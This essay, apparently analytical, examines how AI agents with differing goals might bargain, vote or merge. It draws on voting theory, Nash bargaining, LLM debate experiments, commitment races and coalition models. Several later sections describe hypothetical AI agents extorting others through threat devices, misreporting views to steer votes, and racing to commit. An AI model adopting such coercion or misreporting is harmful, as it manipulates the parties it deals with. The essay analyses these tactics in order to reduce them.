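This early deal makes the outcome more equal, whereas the early merger in the electricity example gave everything to one side. The agents in that example gained by letting the electricity go to whichever of them turned out, by luck, to be able to produce more with it. The countries gain by insuring each other against losing, because luck determines which of them can seize the resources.

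The argument depends on both sides being risk-averse. If each country valued every unit equally, the gamble at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units to each. Together the gambles would be worth 10,001, slightly more than the 10,000 available, so no deal could satisfy both. An AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would be in this position. It might still sign a deal to avoid losses from a conflict, but not because the winner was uncertain.

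Forethought also favors these deals from an impartial point of view, because they would leave power less concentrated and let different value systems trade. A country that is ahead has some reason to hold out, since its bargaining position may improve. Forethought replies that the country behind can offer it a larger share of the surplus for signing now.

Factors other than AI may also shift the odds. In a Forethought podcast (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and how this could affect a bargain with China.

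Enforcement is a serious obstacle, because a country that becomes sure of winning has every reason to break its promise. Forethought suggests several remedies:

- The two sides could grow in step, with neither ever far enough ahead to win by a single betrayal. This requires each to see what the other is building, and the decisive technologies may be easy to hide.
- Each could hand some of its decisions to AI systems that would punish violations, even by their own side. The other side would have to check that these systems really work as described.
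- They could jointly build an armed AI enforcer, much as Finnveden and colleagues describe, or merge functions, as European Union members did with trade policy and currency.

All of these methods are untested, and Forethought is unsure whether they would work, though more hopeful than not.

The other main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

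Forethought's proposed safeguards include tests of understanding, rules for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when signed, and a cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10% of their future claim. States could also sign for a limited period, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side is stronger when the period ends can demand better terms, and both sides may race for advantage before then.

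Forethought also considers deals that depend on moral discoveries. Suppose Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources and agree that a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct. Ava values each unit 100 times as much if the theory is correct as she would if it were false, while Ben values resources the same either way. Ben can agree in advance to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it is not. This raises Ava's expected utility from 545 to 1,039.6 and Ben's from 50 to 50.4. A trusted AI system could decide whether the theory is correct, but Ava and Ben would have to agree on which system to use and how to phrase the question.

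In response to a summary that Forethought and finm (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, OscarD, proposed another kind of early agreement. The two countries would build a single superintelligent AI together, and each would have some influence over its values. They could also agree on a process of moral reflection for the AI to follow. Each side presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values, so both might expect to gain, as in Critch's bets. OscarD thinks this would reduce the risk of war and threats between two blocs that spread into space.

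Michael Dickens replied that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out such a plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research, and track AI chips to verify compliance. This would postpone the question of whose values prevail. If neither side pulled ahead in the meantime, the uncertainty that makes a sharing deal attractive would remain. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that prospects for AI diplomacy between the two countries have improved since their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

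Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. This would reduce the risk of locking in a mistake. But those successors will know who won, and the winner may have the most influence over how they read the principles. The parties would therefore need to decide early who will interpret the principles, even if they left the terms for later.

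## The order of voting and of speaking

Agents that can't settle the terms of a merger by bargaining could vote on them instead. Majority voting uses only each agent's ranking of the options, so it needs no common scale for utilities. But with three or more options, the winner can depend on the order in which they are voted on.

Suppose the research, habitat and cheap-goods agents have three draft constitutions for their merged agent. Draft X gives the most weight to research, draft Y to habitat and draft Z to cheap goods.

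| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | X | Y | Z |
| Habitat | Y | Z | X |
| Cheap goods | Z | X | Y |

The agents for research and cheap goods both prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by two votes to one. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. This is a majority cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever draft the agents adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

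Suppose the agents vote between two of three drafts, X, Y and Z, and then vote between the winner and the third. If they start with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. In this example, the draft introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the constitution.

Agents that look ahead can change this result, but the outcome still depends on the order of voting. When the vote between X and Y comes first, the research agent can foresee that X would lose to Z, the option it likes least, so it does better to vote for Y, which then beats Z.

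| First vote | Last to enter | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | X | X | Z |
| X against Z | Y | Y | X |

The rankings are symmetric, so any rule that treats the agents alike and the drafts alike must produce a three-way tie. The agents could draw lots to break the tie, but then the constitution would depend on chance.

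### Arrow's theorem and Plott's condition

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more agents into a group ranking of three or more options. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings, and the group ranking is always complete and transitive. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C.
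- If every agent prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- No agent is a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting meets the last three conditions but fails the first, as the cycle shows. The Borda count always gives a transitive ranking but fails the third condition, because an agent can change how the group ranks two options by moving another option up or down its ballot. Nash's rule fails the third condition too, because its comparison of two deals also depends on the disagreement point.

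As *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) notes, an obvious way around the theorem is to ask for less than a transitive group ranking. Arrow had wanted one partly so that the final choice would not depend on the path to it. In 1973 the economist Charles Plott turned that aim into a condition of its own, called path independence. If C(S) is the option or options that a rule chooses from a menu S, then for any two menus S and T

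C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

If the agents split the menu, choose from each part and then choose among the winners, they will get the same result as if they had chosen from the whole menu at once.

No rule that follows the majority on every pair can meet this condition in the example. If the agents compare X and Y first, the rule must choose Z from the full menu, but if they compare Y and Z first, it must choose X. When a firm's choices among contracts break the condition, the firm may regret rejecting earlier offers, and whoever arranges the order of review can favor particular applicants (Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues, 2023).

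Some rules meet the condition. One rule drops an option only if every agent prefers the same alternative to it. Applied to the three drafts, this rule avoids order dependence by keeping all of them, so it doesn't settle which one to adopt.

Nash's rule also meets Plott's condition as long as the disagreement point stays fixed. It picks the deal with the largest product of gains, so the best of the winners from each part of a menu is also the best overall. Bargaining in stages can affect the outcome when each deal becomes the disagreement point for the next.

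### Agenda control

If three agents rank three drafts at random, their majority preferences will usually not form a cycle. But cycles are almost unavoidable when proposals can vary continuously along two or more dimensions. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who each have an ideal point and prefer whichever of two proposals is closer to it. Unless there is a proposal that no other can beat, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other.

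Suppose the constitution must set the percentages of the merged agent's output that go to savings and to defence. Research wants 10 and 10, habitat wants 20 and 10, and cheap goods wants 10 and 20. The current draft has 13 and 13, and the chair offers four alternatives in turn.

| Savings, defence | Distance from research's ideal | From habitat's | From cheap goods' | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
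| 13, 13 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | (current draft) |
| 16, 16 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Habitat, cheap goods |
| 16, 5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Research, habitat |
| 5, 5 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Research, cheap goods |
| 24, 24 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Habitat, cheap goods |

A majority approves every step, yet all three agents prefer the first draft to the final one. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions too, a chair can generally reach outcomes that everyone considers worse than some alternative.

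The chair's power depends on strong assumptions. The chair must know every voter's preferences and be free to offer any number of proposals in any order. The voters must vote sincerely and respond to even tiny differences. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) discusses what happens when some of these assumptions are dropped. If the current draft must enter the voting last, as parliamentary procedure usually requires, the chair can obtain only proposals that beat that draft directly. If the chair must announce the whole agenda in advance and the voters look ahead, it can't obtain a proposal that loses both to the current draft and to everything that beats the current draft. Either restriction would prevent the chair from obtaining 24 and 24.

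Even when voters are sincere and the chair has full control of the agenda, moving the outcome far from the centre takes many votes. Feld and colleagues use a measure called the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. In the example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of ideal points, with a radius of about 2.9 and its centre very close to the starting draft. One vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most twice the radius, or about 5.9 points. The yolk is smaller when the agents are closer to having a common median, so the chair can move the outcome less with each vote.

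An AI chair that could inspect the other agents' code might know their preferences much better than a human chair does, and could easily calculate a long agenda. But voters with the same abilities could foresee the agenda's outcome.

### Judgments that depend on one another

Order can also matter when agents vote on yes-or-no questions, if the answers to some questions constrain the answers to others. Suppose the three agents must decide whether to build a computing centre on a marsh. They agree to build if and only if two statements are both true:

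- p: the marsh is the cheapest site.
- q: the marsh would recover from the building work.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Habitat | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap goods | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a court of three judges can face it when a verdict depends on two separate findings.

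*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002; journal version 2004) studies groups that take such questions one at a time and treat earlier answers as binding. The group follows its majority unless its earlier answers already settle the question. If the agents vote on p and then on q, they accept both, so they must accept "p and q" and build, although two of the three oppose building. If they start with "p and q", they reject it. They then accept whichever of p and q comes next and must reject the other. Either order saves the marsh, but the merged agent's beliefs about the site are opposite in the two cases, which could affect later decisions.

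In another of List's examples, three ministers all oppose a tax rise. Each wants to increase spending on a different pair of areas from education, health and defence, so every increase has a majority of two to one. They agree that increasing all three would require higher taxes. If the ministers vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and must then accept the tax rise. If they rule out the tax rise first, they can approve only the first two increases they vote on.

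List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a question exactly when the group's initial views imply both answers. This also applies to individuals. Someone who finds each of several arguments plausible, without noticing that they conflict, can reach opposite conclusions depending on which argument comes first. A language model with incoherent preferences could have this problem before joining any group.

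A group's decisions can depend on the order of voting even when every member's views are consistent. List considers rules that decide each statement by the votes on that statement alone, give every member equal weight, and allow members to hold any consistent views. None of these rules can guarantee that every question gets an answer that doesn't depend on the order. *The Condorcet set* connects this result to McKelvey's work, since in both cases path dependence arises from majority decisions that are inconsistent with one another.

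Path dependence also gives agents a reason to lie. If the agents vote on p first, the habitat agent can prevent the building by voting against p, even though it believes p. List shows that under majority voting, no single agent can gain by misreporting its views if every voting order would give the same answers.

### What it costs to remove the effect of order

The agents could avoid order dependence in several ways, each with a cost.

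| Rule | Result for the marsh | What the agents give up |
|---|---|---|
| Require unanimity | No answer to any question | The ability to decide when anyone dissents |
| Follow the research agent | Build | Equal influence |
| Vote on p and q, then deduce the rest | Build | The majority's view on building |
| Vote only on "p and q" | Don't build | A shared view of the reasons |

A supermajority rule is a milder version of unanimity. List shows that a group deciding k separate questions never reaches opposite answers if it accepts a statement only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Here k is 3, so a statement would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three votes in a group of three agents. A larger group could accept a statement despite some dissent. But the group could still leave questions unanswered, and the order could still affect which ones.

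The agents would give up nothing if their disagreements had a simple enough structure. Suppose they could line up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of agents, the majority then always agrees with the middle agent, so its answers are consistent and the order makes no difference. The same is true of McKelvey's voters if their ideal points all lie on one line. The research, habitat and cheap-goods agents have three separate goals, so they are less likely to fit this pattern than agents who disagree only about, say, how much risk to take.

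### Speaking first in a debate

The order in which language models speak in a discussion can change the verdict, even though they don't have to treat earlier statements as binding. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose the posts that divided human commenters most. The models chose among five verdicts, including that the poster was at fault, that everybody was and that nobody was. They debated until they agreed or reached the limit of four rounds.

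In the simultaneous format, the models replied without seeing each other's answers from the same round.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

These percentages cover all the dilemmas, including those where the models agreed at once and had no reason to change. Claude and GPT disagreed at first on 33.9% of dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict on about five in six of those dilemmas, and GPT on about one in eleven.

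In the sequential format, the second model saw the first model's answer before replying. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT did. GPT had hardly ever changed its verdict in the simultaneous debates, but it usually went along with Claude when Claude spoke first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, an AI model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from the previous round, from conformity, its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given. The table shows the factor by which each multiplies the odds of a verdict, so 1 means no effect.

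| | Own verdict in the previous round | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round | Each matching verdict in previous rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 | 1.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 | 0.99 |

GPT therefore had both the most inertia and the most conformity within a round. It tended to keep its own verdict once it had given one, but to adopt another model's if that model spoke first. In further debates, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 had slightly more inertia than GPT but didn't conform. It was less likely to give a verdict if another model had just given it.

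If Claude had ignored GPT's answer, the two should have agreed in the first round about 66% of the time, as they did when they answered simultaneously. They agreed only 40% of the time, which suggests that either seeing GPT's answer or the sequential format itself pushed Claude away from agreement. A conformity estimate close to 1 doesn't explain the lower rate.

Order also mattered with three models, which reached a consensus on nearly every dilemma. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the poster of blame in over 70% of dilemmas, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Where a less conformist model speaks in the order could therefore affect how far the first speaker's verdict spreads, which also matters for cascades in larger populations.

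Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once. When they asked each model about the same dilemmas without a debate partner, GPT matched its first-round debate verdict about 86% of the time, Claude about 75% and Gemini only 54%. We therefore can't tell from one run whether order decided a particular dilemma, but the difference between 90% and 40% across 1,000 dilemmas is much too large to be such noise. All three were older models that didn't reason before answering, and newer ones may respond differently to speaking order.

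The debates also give some evidence about values. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models initially disagreed but reached a consensus, the overlap between their stated values rose by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% when they never agreed. The models may have persuaded each other, but a model that switched to another's verdict would probably also borrow its reasons, even if it wasn't persuaded. Nobody tested whether the change lasted beyond the debate.

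### Groups of identical models

If agents with the same utility function merged, Harsanyi's theorem would give the merged agent that function, however the agents were weighted. But the judgments of a group of identical language models can differ from those its members give alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model answered alone, and then copies of it discussed the same dilemmas in groups of two or three for six rounds.

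In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for a model alone. Google's Gemma 3 changed the most, while GPT-4.1 changed significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly for less direct harm, such as flipping a switch.

The members of each group were copies of one model, so the result can't come from averaging different starting values or from any choice of bargaining weights. But discussion also gave the models much more text to work from than they had alone, so the change might come from longer deliberation rather than the presence of others. Having one model argue with itself for six rounds would help separate these explanations.

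The reason for the change is also unclear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups cared more impartially about everyone's welfare when results from all the models were pooled, but their separate estimates show a decrease for five of the six models. Willingness to cause harm for a good end rose in five of the six, which fits the main result better. Human groups also become more accepting of such harm, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences.

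### Training models to negotiate

Developers can also train models to reach agreements. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to negotiate with a copy of itself. They used 1,100 dilemmas and wrote 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as one agent whose goal was to cut costs and another whose goal was the highest quality. The two agents had up to seven turns each to agree on a plan. A second language model judged whether they had agreed and scored the plan from 0 to 5, with failure to agree scoring zero. Training then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of dialogue that led to higher scores.

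The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another AI judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent answer. Training on the same scoring standard without a negotiating partner made the model worse than the original at resolving conflicts, so practice at negotiation may have helped. But the two training methods also used different questions.

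The agents already agreed most of the time before training, partly because they were instructed to consider each other's goals and to promote a shared ideal called collective agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Agents with no shared ideal might agree less often. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement could mean hasty compromise.

They didn't measure how well each agreement served the two opposing goals. The agent in training always spoke first and wrote the final summary, and either role could have given that agent's goal an advantage. To test this, an experimenter could run every dilemma twice, swapping the goals between the two agents, and check whether the terms of the agreement changed.

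## Bargaining power, threats and coalitions

A vote counts each agent once, but an agent that expects to win a fight may reject the result if outvoted. In bargaining, its strength affects the result through the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the agents reach no agreement.

### Fighting as the fallback

Suppose the research agent would beat the habitat agent in a war with probability p. The war would destroy a fraction c of the region's resources, and the winner would take the rest. Each agent's utility is its share of the original total. Without a deal, research expects p(1 − c) and habitat expects (1 − p)(1 − c). Together they expect 1 − c, so a deal saves c, and under the Nash bargaining solution each side gets half of the saving. Research's share is therefore

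p(1 − c) + c/2 = p + c(1/2 − p)

With p = 0.6, the shares are:

| Resources destroyed by war | Research expects from war | Research gets from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0 | 0.50 |

In his account of the values handshake, Alexander assumed that each side's share would be proportional to its strength. Nash's bargaining solution gives that split only if war would destroy nothing or the sides are equally strong. Otherwise the stronger side gets a share smaller than its chance of winning, because as the likely winner it has more to lose from the war's destruction.

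War may also harm one side more than the other. If it would reduce research's payoff by a and habitat's by b, research gets p + (b − a)/2. Suppose research would lose only 0.02 because its computers are underground, while habitat would lose 0.3 because wetlands would burn. Research's share rises to 0.74, although its chance of winning is still 0.6. Goals that are easy to damage would therefore get less weight in the mixture.

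A deal may be impossible if both sides are too confident of winning a war. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources being divided, the research side puts its chance of winning at 70%, and the habitat side puts its own at 60%. The research side will then accept no less than 56% of the original resources, and the habitat side no less than 48%. These demands total 104%, so no division can satisfy both.

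### Compromise between opposed goals

Two sides can gain from a deal even if fighting destroys nothing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AGI. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with even odds each expects 50.

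The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik estimates that each side might value this deal at about 60. Both gain because each can satisfy its most important concerns first.

Tomasik also works through a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. If the welfarists get W from a deal, the ecologists can get at most 100 − W²/100. The Nash product, (W − 20)(20 − W²/100), peaks at W = 33.3. The other row of this table uses the same curve with even odds.

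| Ecologists' chance of winning | Ecologists: race, then deal | Welfarists: race, then deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 63.1 | 50, 60.8 |
| 80% | 80, 88.9 | 20, 33.3 |

Both sides do better with a deal whether the welfarists' chance of winning is 50% or 20%, but the welfarists get about 27 points less from the deal at 20%. Tomasik accepts that compromises have to follow power, regardless of our intuitions about fairness.

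A system can also gain leverage by offering something the other side values. In another of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximiser is twice as strong as a staple maximiser, which suggests that they should divide their resources two to one. Then somebody designs a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple maximiser can now offer to make these staples in return for more than a third of the resources.

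Some agents would rather gamble than compromise. If an agent values a happy brain by the square of its size, a brain made from all the available matter M is worth M² to it, and one made from half the matter is worth M²/4. An even chance of getting all the matter is therefore worth M²/2, twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

### Paying for a better fallback

If strength earns a larger share, each side has a reason to build weapons that neither intends to use. Suppose one side values research, the other values habitat, and they are dividing resources worth 1. Each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the total weapons, and a conflict would destroy a fraction c of the resources. When each side has spent g on weapons, spending a little more raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4g). Under Nash's solution, its share of the resources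 rises at 1 − c times that rate. Each side stops buying weapons when the resources gained from spending a little more only equal the amount spent, which happens at g = (1 − c)/4.

If war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side spends 20% of them on weapons, so together they use up 40% without fighting. Dividing everything strictly by strength would be worse, with each side spending 25%. If each side always got half, neither would buy weapons.

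*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* studies this problem for two countries that arm before negotiating and can trade if they settle. It compares Nash's solution with two others, splitting the surplus and equal sacrifice. Rules that respond more to what each country would get from war lead to more arming and more waste, although the gains from trade also affect which rule does best.

AI systems might avoid some of this waste by predicting how an arms race would end and bargaining on that basis, but the system with better prospects in the race would still get the larger share.

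### Patience and moving first

An agent can have bargaining power without being able to hurt anybody. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two parties who take turns proposing how to divide something worth 1. A party that rejects an offer makes the next one, but the delay makes any deal worth less. Party 1 values a share received one round later at a fraction d₁ of the same share now, and party 2 at a fraction d₂. The more patient a party is, the closer its fraction is to 1.

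Let x be what party 1 gets when it proposes and y what party 2 gets when it proposes. Party 1 needs to offer only enough to match what party 2 would get by waiting a round, which is d₂y, so x = 1 − d₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d₁x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

The other party accepts at once, because it can't gain by waiting.

Suppose research proposes first, with discount factors d₁ = 0.99 and d₂ = 0.95. Research gets 0.05/0.0595, or about 0.84. If habitat proposes first, research still gets about 0.83, so patience matters far more than the first move here. The first move matters more when both sides are impatient. For example, if both have a discount factor of 0.5, the first proposer gets two-thirds.

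Small differences can matter even more if each party loses a fixed amount per round. Rubinstein shows that the first proposer gets everything if it loses less per round than the other party. If it loses more, it gets only what the other party loses per round. Suppose research proposes first and loses 0.01 of the prize per round, while habitat loses 0.02. Research gets the whole prize, but if the losses were swapped, it would get only 0.01.

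An agent's goals can affect how patient it is. A habitat agent that loses some wetland every month has to settle quickly, while a research agent whose experiments can wait does not. The mixture would then favor goals that can wait, even if the two agents were equally strong and skilled. In Liang and Xu's experiments with language models, patience also had the largest influence on the shares.

### Threats

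Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended bargaining theory to parties that can choose their fallbacks. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and they then bargain with those threats as the disagreement point. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, explain that Nash's theory of cooperative games assumes that agreements are enforceable and that threats can't be taken back.

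Suppose the parties are dividing a total T and can transfer utility one for one, as with money. If their threats would leave them with d₁ and d₂, Nash's solution gives party 1

(T + d₁ − d₂)/2

Party 1 gains as much by lowering party 2's fallback by one unit as by raising its own by one unit. It should therefore choose the threat that makes d₁ − d₂ (its own fallback minus party 2's) as large as possible, while party 2 tries to make this difference as small as possible.

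*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) calculates the result for a game that fits two hot-dog sellers. Each can work at an airport or on a beach, where there are more customers. The payoffs are:

| | Second seller at the airport | Second seller on the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First seller at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First seller on the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The sellers make the most together, 680, when the first has the beach to itself. To divide the 680, we consider a contest in which the first seller tries to increase the difference between their payoffs and the second tries to reduce it. The first always does better in this contest by choosing the beach. The second can then reduce the difference from 520 to 200 by going there too, so without a deal they would get 300 and 100. A deal adds 280 to the total, which they split equally, for final payoffs of 440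 and 240. Under the deal, the first seller pays the second 160 to stay at the airport.

This result is called the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai report that when utility is transferable, all the major two-party solutions with variable threats coincide, including those of Nash, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

Without a deal, the second seller would go to the beach anyway, because 100 is more than 80. But the same formula also rewards threats whose only purpose is to hurt. Suppose research and habitat are dividing a fund worth 1 and neither gets anything without a deal, so each gets half. Research then builds a device that, if used, would take 0.6 from habitat and 0.1 from research. The disagreement point becomes −0.1 for research and −0.6 for habitat. Research now gets 0.75 and habitat gets 0.25, even though research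 never uses the device and its goals haven't changed.

If habitat refused the demand, research would lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat, so a research agent that was free to reconsider would back down. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties bargain repeatedly and can sign contracts. AI systems might also make a threat credible in a single meeting if they could rewrite their own code and let the other side inspect it.

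### Races to commit

An agent that can bind itself to a position can gain bargaining power without being able to harm the other agents. Suppose each agent can commit before the talks to refusing any share of the fund below 0.8.

| | Habitat stays flexible | Habitat commits |
|---|---|---|
| Research stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Research commits | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

If research commits first and habitat finds out, habitat does best to accept a share of 0.2, though it would have had 0.8 if it had committed first. The goals and the fund are the same in both cases, so the shares depend only on which commits first. A small network delay could determine which goal gets four times the weight of the other.

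If neither agent can see what the other has done, both may commit. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.6, so the other does equally well by committing or staying flexible. Both commit 36% of the time, and then neither gets anything. Each agent's expected share is 0.32, compared with 0.5 if commitments were impossible.

*The Commitment Races Problem*, a 2019 forum post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes why an agent may want to commit before it has thought carefully. While it is thinking, it might learn that another agent has already committed. Thinking first would help it avoid a disastrous clash, but it could lose the advantage of moving first. Faster and more capable agents are therefore not necessarily safe from such races.

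### Refusing to reward threats

One remedy is for an agent to commit to never giving in to threats. If the research agent knows that the device will never make the habitat agent pay, building it can only lose the research agent money. The commitment works best if agents that might threaten it can see it before they decide what to build.

The agents would need to agree on what counts as a threat. A reasonable test is whether a party would take the action even if announcing it couldn't win any concessions. By this test, the hot-dog seller's move to the beach isn't a threat, because the seller would go anyway, but Research's use of its device is, because Research would never use it otherwise. War can be harder to classify, because an agent that expects to gain territory by fighting might attack without demanding anything first. Refusing to bargain with such an agent could bring on the war.

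The policy also fails if the other side doesn't know about it or has already committed to carrying out its threat. Habitat then loses 0.6 instead of accepting a share of 0.25. And if two agents are both committed to refusing extortion but have different ideas of a fair share, each could regard the other's demand as extortion, and both could end up with nothing.

A softer policy is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose habitat thinks half the fund is fair and research demands 0.8. If habitat accepts with probability 0.6, research expects 0.48, so it would do better to ask for half. If research sincerely believes 0.6 is fair, habitat can accept with probability 0.82 and still leave research with slightly less than half on average. Small disagreements about fairness would therefore usually end in a deal. But habitat must sometimes turn down an offer that is better than nothing,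 and research must be able to work out or observe the policy.

Another approach is to change the bargaining rule. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* examines an extension of the coco value to larger groups, which treats the group as if it had split into two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. This again rewards the ability to harm, so the post looks for rules that depend less on threats. But agents can adopt such a rule only if the strongest threatener agrees, or if the others can refuse to deal with that agent without suffering too much.

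### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents could also try to make failed threats less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2022) considers people who send representatives to bargain for them. Even if these people have no idea how the representatives will behave or how likely a clash is, they can change the representatives' instructions so that neither person ends up worse off, however the bargaining would have gone.

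In the commitment example, suppose the owners of the research and habitat agents agree in advance that if both agents commit, arbitration will use up half the fund and give each side a quarter. They tell their agents to bargain as if a clash would still leave them with nothing. The agents still clash 36% of the time, but each owner's expected share rises from 0.32 to 0.41. The owners gain whatever the probability of a clash is, so they don't need to estimate it.

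The instruction to behave as before is essential because agents that took the arbitration into account would always commit, since 0.25 is better than the 0.2 they would get by giving in. Every negotiation would then end in arbitration, and each owner would get only 0.25. Each owner therefore has to verify both how the other's agent was built and what it has signed.

A related idea is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal for others to threaten instead of its original ones. Habitat's designers might make it care as much about a worthless token as about a wetland. A threatener could then threaten to destroy the token, and carrying out the threat would destroy nothing of real value. This works only if the threatener finds the token at least as good a target as the wetland, and if the designers keep the agent from conceding more to protect the token than it would have conceded to protect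 the wetland.

Neither method makes the division of the fund fairer. The agent that commits first still gets 0.8, so the mixture depends on speed as much as before. There may also be several ways to replace a clash, some better for research and others better for habitat, and the owners would have to bargain over these too.

### Coalitions that must survive their own splits

With three or more parties, an agent's bargaining power also depends on who will side with it. Tomasik notes that a compromise among many factions can fail even if it gives each faction more than it could get alone, because some factions might do better by breaking away together.

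In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model groups whose members can't make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the group's total power can expel everyone else, and expelled members lose their power and get nothing. Members of the final coalition divide the resources, and those with a larger share of its power get more. We can assume that the division is proportional to power.

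Agents look ahead before they join a coalition. Suppose there are three agents, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two have a majority of the total power of 12, so they could remove the third. But the stronger of the two would then have a majority on its own and could remove its partner. For example, if the agents with powers of 3 and 4 removed the strongest agent, the agent with 4 would remove the agent with 3. The weaker member of every pair can foresee this, so it refuses to join, and all three agents stay.

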